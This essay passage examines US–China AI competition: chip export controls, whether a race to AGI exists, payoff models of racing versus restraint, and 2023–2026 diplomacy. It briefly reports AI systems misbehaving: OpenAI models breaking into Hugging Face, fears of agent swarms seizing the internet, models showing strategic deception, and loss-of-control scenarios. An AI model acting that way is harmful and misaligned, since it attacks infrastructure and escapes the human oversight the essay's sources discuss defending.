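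Chinese factories have not closed the gap in hardware. Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and will fall to 2.2 percent in 2027, according to a forecast in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). Huawei's output could double over those two years and its share would still fall this far if Nvidia's output grew nearly fivefold. But for a country trying to match American clusters, the share matters more than the number of chips Huawei makes.

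The gap between models narrowed much faster. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of anonymous answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent in January 2024 and 1.7 percent in February 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index (cited in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, 2025). Critics often point to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose V3 and R1 models rivaled American ones that winter.

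These figures are a poor test of the current controls. DeepSeek trained on H800s, which Nvidia could sell legally until BIS tightened the limits in October 2023, so the models of early 2025 reflect the loophole in the first rule more than the effect of later ones. Votes on chat answers also measure what users like, which can hide large differences on difficult tasks. A narrow gap does not show that the controls failed either, because without them China might have caught up or taken the lead. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports a CNBC forecast that tighter access to chips, along with efforts to prevent distillation, could widen the American lead through 2027. The article appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, which has little reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy.

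Chip export controls probably had some unintended effects. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that companies in China placed more value on systems they could run and modify themselves because their access to chips and foreign models was uncertain. If so, the controls may have encouraged developers to publish model weights, which the controls cannot recall.

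### What a delay is worth

The best argument for the controls is that compute is still the main thing Chinese laboratories lack. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor "if they had access to arbitrarily large amounts of compute". If Huawei can make only a few percent of what Nvidia makes, every large shipment of H200s adds substantially to China's training capacity. On this view, smuggling and renting compute offshore are reasons to enforce the rules better, since even imperfect controls raise a rival's costs.

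Critics answer that a delay can do more harm than good. The Cairo Review's essay argues that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and that no military-linked firm would send sensitive data to a foreign cloud, so rules against renting computing power offshore do little to weaken the Chinese army. The essay also warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might move against the island. Some experts add that the controls make talks on AI safety harder. A study of thirty semiconductor companies, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, found no evidence that export controls had hindered innovation at the affected firms, but it doesn't measure how much compute Chinese AI developers went without.

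Much of this disagreement is about timing. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that controls hold Chinese laboratories back by two years but lead China to build a self-sufficient chip industry by 2033 instead of 2040. Someone who expects AI to transform military power by 2029 will think the controls are worthwhile, while someone who expects this in 2040 will think the United States has given up its leverage before needing it.

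The H200 episode partly tested the idea that selling chips to China keeps it dependent, because Washington offered the chips and Beijing kept most of them out. China's leaders may have wanted a domestic industry regardless of U.S. policy. But they also reportedly feared that chips routed through American inspection might contain hidden vulnerabilities, and four years of controls had given them more reason to doubt that future shipments would arrive.

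## Is the US–China AI race a fact or a framing?

A government that believed it was racing for a decisive weapon would probably not sell its rival an important component, as Washington tried to do with the H200 chip, and the rival would probably not refuse it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* interprets the loosening of export controls as a sign that even the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Alternatively, both governments may have had a longer contest in mind.

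Talk of a US–China AI race can mean any of three claims. The mildest is that the two countries compete in AI. A stronger one is that both are racing toward the same decisive capability, usually AGI or superintelligence. The strongest is that whoever gets there first will stay ahead for good. The evidence for competition is overwhelming, but there is little public sign that the Chinese government is racing toward AGI, and the claim that the lead would be permanent rests mostly on theory.

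### Competition in many areas at once

Most skeptics accept that the two countries compete. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, by a longtime consultant to American companies in China, calls the competition real but criticizes the strategy built on it. Jake Sullivan, writing in Foreign Affairs after he left office, described a rivalry that spans semiconductors, AI, biotechnology and clean energy. He argued that Washington needs a clear definition of success to prevail.

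That definition is hard to give because the two countries lead in different areas. In July 2025, Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* counted at least five separate races, including the races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organizations, to spread it through the economy and to shape the technology that other countries use. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, developed the point in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026). According to that essay, American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies around 10 percent. But the two countries' best models hardly differ on everyday work such as summarizing documents or writing routine code. Chinese companies may also take the lead in cheap models for foreign customers and in robots and factories.

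Kahl expects an "asymmetric" form of bipolarity, with each country leading in some areas and neither winning outright. He thought that selling H200s to China made this more likely. His forecast assumes that a lead in the most advanced models doesn't carry over into other areas. Someone who expects AGI soon would answer that a machine able to do most intellectual work could also design robots, run factories and write cheaper software. On that view, the race to build such a machine is the one that matters, because it would decide the others.

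### Is Beijing trying to reach AGI first?

Several American companies say they are trying to build AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both want democracies to develop it before authoritarian states do. The American government has been less single-minded. A congressional advisory commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, but *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) observed that most politicians still wanted a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence. Trump's officials disagreed among themselves. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweighed the risks of imperfect alignment.

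China's published plans mostly concern the use of AI throughout the economy. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, which prioritizes economic growth and the problems of an aging population. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 mentions AGI, but says only that the country will "explore development paths" toward it. The state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which many countries could adopt, rather than to the atomic bomb.

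Spending also suggests, though less clearly, that China is not racing to build AGI. Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a state project to build AGI by the American method would require. Transformer also compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI, but this leaves out what large Chinese companies such as Alibaba spend on their own models. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China announcement of a 1 trillion yuan investment, which is much more than either figure. But credit for an entire industry is evidence of industrial policy, which a government can pursue without trying to reach AGI first.

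Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Chinese researchers disagree more than American ones about how to build it. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think that a truly general intelligence would need a body that acts in the physical world. If they are right, American companies would not reach general intelligence by adding compute to language models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* casts doubt on the claim that China is racing, but it cites an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

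Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh draws the strongest conclusion from this evidence, arguing in the chapter "The most dangerous fiction" that the story of two countries racing for a decisive advantage misrepresents China and could become self-fulfilling. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* includes a similar objection: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon, and that the AGI race was between American companies.

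His position had changed since 2018. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that race rhetoric could encourage developers to neglect safety and increase the risk of conflict, but also thought the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, such as China's newly announced goal of global leadership. Unlike that warning, the later argument depends on whether a race exists, so it could fail if Beijing changed its policy.

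The evidence on China also comes from a small number of researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the preprint behind the Transformer article, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* relies partly on his work. Two of that paper's three authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also wrote *Against racing to AGI*. But the Transformer article's author interviewed China specialists who had reached similar conclusions in their own work, including Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, and anyone can check the published plans.

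Two objections are harder to dismiss. First, China could have a secret program that its public documents omit. Katzke and Futerman think that nobody could hide a superintelligence project for long because satellites could see the enormous data centers it would need. Second, China may be holding back only because it lacks chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on compute would make no sense for laboratories with so few advanced chips and so little capital. If so, American export controls may be part of why China is not racing, and selling it more chips could change that. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in a 2024 essay that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually "wake up" to AGI. Documents from 2025 and 2026 show only that it had not publicly done so by then.

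### Would the first to arrive stay ahead?

The case for urgency depends on what Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition, a lead large enough to let its holder "achieve complete world domination". Advocates of racing usually avoid the term but sometimes describe something close to it. Amodei wrote of "robust military superiority", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if the United States did not win in AI, "then it's game over". Katzke and Futerman point out that such an advantage would require a sudden leap in military power, because a rival could keep up with gradual progress. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because otherwise a losing state could still threaten to destroy the winner's cities.

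The best available evidence is how long past leads have lasted. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. The company revealed little about its methods, but Arbel and Tokson argue that the release showed competitors the approach worked. DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, four months later. Rivals can also use distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a country that speeds up may speed up its competitor too.

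They acknowledge that some leads last. ASML's most advanced lithography machines and American stealth aircraft have stayed ahead for decades because rivals lacked the factories, capital and practical skill to copy them. Ideas about AI spread more easily, through papers, departing employees and public access to models. But frontier AI also depends on ASML's machines, so part of the American lead is the kind that lasts. Four months is therefore a better guide to how fast a method spreads than to how fast a country can copy everything needed to use it at full scale.

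A more recent case is Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find serious flaws in widely used software. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that others, including foreign programs and open-source developers, would match it within six to 18 months. That year, the company also urged Washington to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 through tighter controls. It said these would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic's estimate for Mythos therefore suggests that the lead might be too short without such measures.

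Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, disagrees with the skeptics about whether the race exists. He sees one barely controlled race among a handful of companies and another between the two superpowers. He thinks China's fear is rational because the United States will probably reach superintelligence first, and like the Cairo Review's essay, he warns of a move against Taiwan. Though he considers the race real, he thinks running it is a mistake and wants arms control rather than a faster American effort.

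Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, by contrast, argues that AGI would give its first owner a near-endless monopoly and be "fatal" for the loser. It says both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear the other's success more, so either may release an unfinished system. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted at length in Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, replies that Chinese laboratories are months, not years, behind and would probably follow closely if an American laboratory built superintelligence. He compares this to the atomic bomb, which the United States had to itself for only four years.

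In the Lowy article, Sam Roggeveen thinks the nuclear comparison supports both sides. It mattered enormously who built the bomb first in the Second World War, because that country could use it to end the war. It is less clear that coming second or third made much difference during the Cold War. So the value of a temporary lead depends on whether the country that holds it is willing to use it while it lasts. Politicians who promise to "win the race" rarely say how they would make a lead permanent. Arbel and Tokson observe that a country could do so only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's capacity for AI research or threatening it into submission.

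Self-improvement is the hardest case for the skeptics. If an AI system could design its successor, a lead of a few weeks might grow too fast for anyone to close. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because larger models have brought diminishing returns, and they expect hardware and electricity to limit growth eventually. The political scientist James Fearon thinks states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) contains competing views on whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive abilities in more hands. No one can test these arguments because no such system exists, and the record of o1 and Mythos is little evidence of what a self-improving system would do.

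### When does the framing matter?

A simple game shows how talk of a race could help start one. Suppose each government must choose between restraint, such as slowing work on superintelligence, and racing, without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the government making the choice.

| The government's choice | If the rival restrains itself | If the rival races |
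|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Racing | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best outcome. A government that races alone gains an advantage but risks an accident or a war, so it gets a payoff of 3. Restraint while the rival races is the worst outcome because it leaves the government at the rival's mercy.

Let *p* be the government's estimate of the probability that its rival will restrain itself. The expected value of restraint is 4*p*, and the expected value of racing is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or when *p* is at least two-thirds. A government that puts the probability at 75 percent expects 3 from restraint and 2.75 from racing, so it holds back. If speeches and newspaper stories persuade it that the probability is only 60 percent, it expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it starts to race even though the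 rival has done nothing new. Once the rival notices, its own estimate falls and it races too, leaving both governments with 2 instead of 4.

Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable because neither government gains by changing its choice alone. Arbel and Tokson describe the same process when they call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. International relations scholars would recognize this as a security dilemma, in which each state's defensive steps look threatening to the other.

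Now suppose the payoff for racing against a restrained rival is 5 instead of 3. The expected value of racing becomes 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* expected from restraint for every possible value of *p*. Even a government certain that its rival will hold back does better by racing, 5 against 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and changing either government's view of the other's intentions would not change its choice. To produce restraint, agreements would have to change the payoffs, for instance with penalties severe enough to make cheating unattractive.

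Arguments about China's plans are therefore about *p*, while arguments about lasting victory are about whether the payoff from racing alone is 3 or 5. When Ó hÉigeartaigh points out that Beijing has no AGI project, he gives Washington a reason to raise *p*, but this matters only if Washington doesn't already believe that the first to reach AGI wins everything. A politician who persuades colleagues that victory would be permanent can do more damage to restraint than one who says that China is racing, because that belief turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

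Analysts disagree about which game-theoretic model fits the AI race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, the more pessimistic choice. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, found that adding shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment to the model could create conditions for cooperation. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post, disputes that every side does best by racing whatever the others do.

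Katzke and Futerman make the most detailed case for a trust dilemma. They start from an assumption made by people who want to race, that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power. If so, they argue, a rival would have reason to attack the data centers before anyone finished building it. If its makers lost control of it, they would face an enemy stronger than any army, and if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government. Racing therefore becomes more dangerous the more decisive the weapon would be. They assign a payoff of 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing against a restrained rival, 1 to mutual racing and 0 to restraint against a racing rival. With those numbers, racing is the better choice for Washington only if the chance that China will race is above about 89 percent.

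Aschenbrenner would reject these payoffs. He relied on the idea that a clear leader has time to be careful, which Dafoe had also found plausible. That would make racing alone safer than Katzke and Futerman suppose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that his plan works only if China does not strike first and the US government wants to use its lead to improve safety. Neither side can measure the payoffs, so choosing between the two games means judging dangers that nobody has observed.

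Katzke and Futerman also admit that a state may knowingly take a terrible risk. They imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. If the government considers losing control and falling under Chinese power equally bad, it will build the superintelligence. It would hold back if it thought the chance of China building one was below 10 percent, so exaggerated reports about Chinese plans could lead it to build one.

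Prejudice could have the same effect. Kerry McInerney, an AI ethics researcher, argued in a 2024 article on what she called "Yellow Techno-Peril" that American talk of an AI arms race draws on a long history of anti-Chinese racial rhetoric, including the idea of a clash of civilizations. If she is right, some Americans may assume that China will race even with little evidence, and Chinese restraint would do little to reassure them. It doesn't follow that they are wrong about China, since people may also distrust Beijing because of its military buildup or its treatment of dissidents.

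The game treats each country as a single player that can hold back if it chooses, but the race that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke consider real is between American firms. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google as well as DeepSeek. Even if the US government were certain that China would hold back, it would still have to make its own companies slow down, and each company would have reason to doubt that the others would.

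## Did the race framing prevent cooperation with China on AI risk?

The United States and China reached at least four understandings about AI risk between November 2023 and November 2026, while American officials were describing a race. None of them limits what either country may build. Critics of the race framing blame it for this thin record. According to The Cairo Review, competition has "impeded progress" toward an international framework for safe AI. A stronger claim is that the framing prevented cooperation altogether.

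Critics argue that talk of a race makes concessions harder to defend politically, since giving a rival anything looks like helping it win. They say it also makes each government more suspicious of the other's proposals and reduces contact between the scientists who would have to work out the technical terms of a deal. As a result, they argue, the United States and China fail to reach agreements they would otherwise have made. This last claim is the hardest to prove, because it requires evidence of an agreement that both governments wanted and that only the framing prevented.

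### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

In November 2023, at a British-hosted summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. China signed even though Washington had tightened its chip export controls about two weeks earlier. The British government had refused a call from Liz Truss, a former prime minister, to withdraw China's invitation. But it reserved the second day for like-minded governments, so China had no part in that day's agreement on testing new models before release.

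Later that month Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, one of the former CSET staff behind the chip controls, helped lead the American side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. The talks are good evidence for the critics because the chip controls, which officials had justified on security grounds, became a grievance there.

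In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Eric Schmidt's commission, which did as much as any group to frame AI as a contest with China, had proposed seeking this commitment in 2021. It required little new from Washington, which had made a similar promise with Britain and France in 2022.

Three months later, at a summit in Paris, China signed the closing declaration and the United States did not. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit against both too much regulation and partnerships with authoritarian governments.

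Official contact on AI resumed in 2026. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, described a planned dialogue under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as a follow-up to Donald Trump's May summit with Xi Jinping, but noted a report denying that it would take place. By September 21, the two sides had discussed AI during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi visited Washington a few days later, and the White House announced what Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed on a channel for AI incidents and that the next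 exchange was due by November.

By November 11, Bessent said the dialogue was established but the channel was still being set up. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report on his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said either side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, the subject from which the British hosts had excluded China in 2023.

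Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

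The leaders' meeting continued discussion of the subject, but these reports mention no formal session of the dialogue. The Shenzhen understanding covers more than the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but it is weaker in form because the public knows of it mainly through an American official's television interview. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

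### Racing and negotiating in the same week

In the autumn of 2026, the same officials described AI as a race with China and cooperated with China on AI risk, sometimes on the same day. This suggests that the race framing did not rule out cooperation.

| 2026 | Race talk and controls | Talks and understandings |
|---|---|---|
| September 8 | Bessent: "We can't pause", because China won't | |
| Mid-September | Trump: "Whoever wins AI wins" | |
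| Late September | | Trump and Xi agree on the dialogue and the incident channel |
| November 16 | BIS restricts Chinese companies' remote access to chips | |
| November 19–20 | Trump: "whoever wins SI wins" | Trump and Xi agree on human involvement in military decisions; Trump announces "joint guardrails" |

Trump made both November remarks at one press conference, which Frudd (2026) describes in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. CNBC had asked Bessent how the United States could work with China to limit military AI and still win the race. Bessent replied that these were "two very different" matters and that keeping a human involved had "nothing to do with competition".

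Bessent's reply shows which concessions the race framing makes politically difficult. Human control of weapons is easy to agree on when it is presented as separate from the race, but a slowdown can't be separated because the race is about speed. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, The Week's digest of commentary before the September summit, Trump warns that any effort to regulate AI would help China. Kat Cammack, a Republican in the House, argues there that Beijing would be happy "to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down". She presents caution at home as helping the enemy, which is the political obstacle that critics have in mind.

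Trump also had reasons unrelated to China for refusing limits. He told a reporter after Shenzhen that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", and according to VOA he rejects "any form of globalist regulation". Given these views, he would probably turn down a binding slowdown even without the race framing. Opinion in the country was also divided. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

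### What hostile portrayals do to public support

The political damage from a concession depends partly on voters. Researchers can test voters' reactions by giving one group a threatening description of a rival and another group a neutral one, then asking both whether their country should work with that rival against a common danger. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, wrote in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, that a study had found that negative characterizations of adversaries increase public resistance to cooperating against common threats. He added that the study dealt with the public, not the leaders who make the decisions.

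Falcucci does not name the study, describe its design or say how large the effect was, so readers cannot estimate from his letter how much a hostile portrayal would reduce support. Even a large effect would matter only for some agreements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that threatening descriptions of China reduce support for an AI agreement from 60 to 50 percent. That drop could defeat a treaty, which needs two-thirds of the Senate, but an incident channel needs no vote. In Balzacq's terms, the empowering audience for the channel was the president, who had already decided to set it up.

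Biden and Trump reached the understandings of 2024 and 2026 without asking the Senate to ratify them. This fits the idea that hostility to China pushes cooperation into forms that one president can adopt alone and the next can drop. But presidents of both parties have long preferred executive agreements to treaties on subjects unrelated to China, so the pattern is weak evidence about the race framing.

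### Suspicion and its other sources

Mistrust between the United States and China can arise without AI. Swaine, a specialist on Chinese security policy, begins *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (2026) with a closed-door crisis simulation that he helped organize. The American team thought it was signaling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

Suspicion about AI comes partly from race talk and partly from what each side sees the other doing. According to an Associated Press report quoted in The Week, Chinese leaders regard talk of new safety rules as an attempt to slow their country so that the United States can have a "monopoly". They could cite four years of chip controls as evidence. If American officials stopped talking about a race but kept the controls, Beijing would still have most of its reasons for suspicion.

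The effect of the race framing is easier to see in how Americans interpreted Chinese successes. An essay in Lawfare describes the reaction to DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025. Many people called on the government to ensure that the United States won the AI race, Trump spoke of a "wake-up call", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited DeepSeek as a reason to further restrict China's access to chips. The same event could have prompted calls for talks, since a rival's safety practices matter more when it is more capable.

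### Scientists kept meeting

The evidence on whether contact between American and Chinese scientists has declined is mixed. Stanford's AI Index found that the number of joint AI papers still grew by 2.1 percent in 2021. That was the slowest growth in a decade, but the pandemic had closed borders. In December 2024 the two governments renewed their 1979 science agreement for five years. The new version covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, a category in which Washington includes AI. This restriction, made on security grounds, affects the field where safety researchers would most want to collaborate.

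Unofficial contact continued anyway. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Western scientists such as Yoshua Bengio have met Chinese colleagues such as Andrew Yao since October 2023, first in England and then in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on a list of "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Two and a half years later, Amodei gave self-improvement as his first reason for slowing down. But the scientists could not commit either government to anything.

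Chinese laboratories were also looking for many of the same dangers as American ones. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models in seven areas of severe risk, found chemical and biological risks in most of them, and saw signs that several would engage in strategic deception. The two research communities would probably not have arrived at such similar tests if the race framing had cut them off from each other, so a lack of shared technical ideas is a poor explanation for the absence of agreements.

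### An agreement Beijing would have wanted

Whether the framing blocked an agreement "otherwise within reach" depends on what Beijing wanted. In *China is scared of AI* (2026), published shortly before the September summit, Kyle Chan, who had testified before Congress in April on competition with China, argues that American safety experts too often assume the Chinese share their fears. Chinese policymakers worry more about deepfakes of their leaders, chatbots that give the wrong answer about Tiananmen Square, and a mass movement that could threaten the Communist Party. Most new public models must pass government tests before release, but the tests target these political and social risks.

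Chinese companies also work on AI that improves AI, but they have less compute and have progressed more slowly, so they believe any loss of human control is a long way off. Chan asks why China would accept a slowdown when it does not think a crisis is near and its companies are trying to catch up. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that China also has an economic reason to refuse, because it is adding electricity capacity much faster than the United States and a slowdown would limit it just as that advantage began to matter.

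This is the strongest rival explanation, because it predicts that China would have refused a slowdown however Washington framed the contest. But if the chip controls help make dangerous AI seem remote to Chinese companies, American policy has also weakened Beijing's interest in a joint slowdown. In that case, the race framing did more damage through the export controls it helped justify than through what officials said about China at summits.

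Other agreements look more feasible. Chan sees two large risks beginning to get official attention in China. The first is cyberattacks, after Anthropic's Mythos model led the head of the country's main security agency to warn that critical infrastructure was vulnerable. The second is AI that operates beyond human control. Chinese state media widely covered the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an AI infrastructure company, and that month Xi mentioned the risk of "loss of control". Neither government wants terrorists to design viruses with AI. The critics' case is most plausible on these subjects, where the two sides share an interest and have signed little so far. However, nobody has produced a Chinese proposal on any of them that Washington rejected because it was racing, or an American proposal that Beijing rejected for the same reason.

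### Trade, Taiwan and nuclear weapons

The United States and China have many disputes besides AI, and some of them show how cooperation fares when an AI race isn't a factor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) surveys the state of nuclear arms control. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The main obstacles to extending it were Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal. The nuclear nonproliferation treaty conference, held every five years, ended that year without consensus, and in July China tested a missile over the Pacific.

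Governments had built the nuclear arms control system over half a century, and it was failing in the same year that Washington and Beijing set up an incident channel for AI. Perry World House suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear domain may have more potential than agreements on other AI or nuclear issues. Nuclear weapons are a demanding comparison because states have treated them as a matter of survival since 1945. Still, the comparison suggests that a general breakdown in trust accounts for much of the difficulty, and that concern about AI has sometimes helped negotiators find a subject they could still discuss.

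Trade had a similar mixed influence. The September summit produced both the AI channel and a two-month extension of the tariff truce. The two delegations had discussed AI as part of trade consultations, under a treasury secretary, whereas an official from Biden's National Security Council had helped lead the Geneva talks. Discussing AI alongside tariffs and chips gave negotiators something to bargain with, as in normal politics, but it also meant that a quarrel over tariffs could end the discussion of AI.

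### Can a warning about China go with a call to slow down?

Dario Amodei tried to combine the two messages in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The Hugging Face attack also alarmed him. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar motives could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior, but he now thought that "even an extra year or two" spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

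He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic immediately committed to. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

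Amodei also argued in the essay that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian states, a passage Shultz (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. He warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, because Chinese projects would either lose control of their systems or use them to dominate democracies militarily. He therefore wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to prevent Chinese companies from distilling American models.

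The two messages conflict on timing, because the slowdown can last only as long as the American lead. Mint's *America versus China* cites a Mozilla report that puts the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, just 4.4 months behind the top proprietary American ones. If that is roughly the American lead, a slowdown under Amodei's rule could last less than five months, though he hopes for a year or two. The figure is only a rough guide to that lead because it compares open models with closed ones. To gain a year, the United States would have to lengthen its lead through stricter controls or persuade China to slow down too. Amodei wants both, but stricter controls give Beijing a reason to refuse the slowdown.

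Beijing refused the proposal, and its foreign ministry called it fearmongering. The Global Times, a party newspaper, described it as an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. It is hard to say how much Amodei's wording mattered. A slowdown that bound both countries would preserve the American lead however he described China, and Chinese officials could see this.

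Trump accepted the danger from China but rejected the slowdown, calling it a "sick conspiracy". Amodei may have hoped that a hard line on Beijing would make caution acceptable to an administration that wanted to win. If so, it didn't work on Trump, who saw the danger from China as a reason to go faster. The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan, as did Elon Musk, so the combination of a hard line and a slowdown persuaded people who already had reasons to worry about losing control of their own systems.

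Shultz complained that Amodei's China passage implied, without evidence, that nobody in China cares about losing control of AI. Xi's remarks in July count against that implication. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he argued that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that in Chinese hands it would obey Beijing. This is not quite fair, because the passage covers both possibilities. Bauschard also asked how a small lead in models would turn into military domination. That question is harder to answer, since factories, energy and alliances also decide wars.

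Falcucci thought that Amodei might be right about the threat but wrong to lead with it. He suggested stressing what both countries stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which Amodei himself had mentioned. The precedent supports Amodei in one respect, since Washington and Moscow signed arms agreements in the 1970s while describing each other as mortal threats. But by then both sides knew that each could destroy the other, whereas Amodei asked China to accept limits while it was behind and the United States was trying to keep it there. In a CBS interview, Amodei was more optimistic about a narrower treaty against using AI to make biological weapons, which would not require either country to give up a lead.

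### Foreclosed, delayed or narrowed

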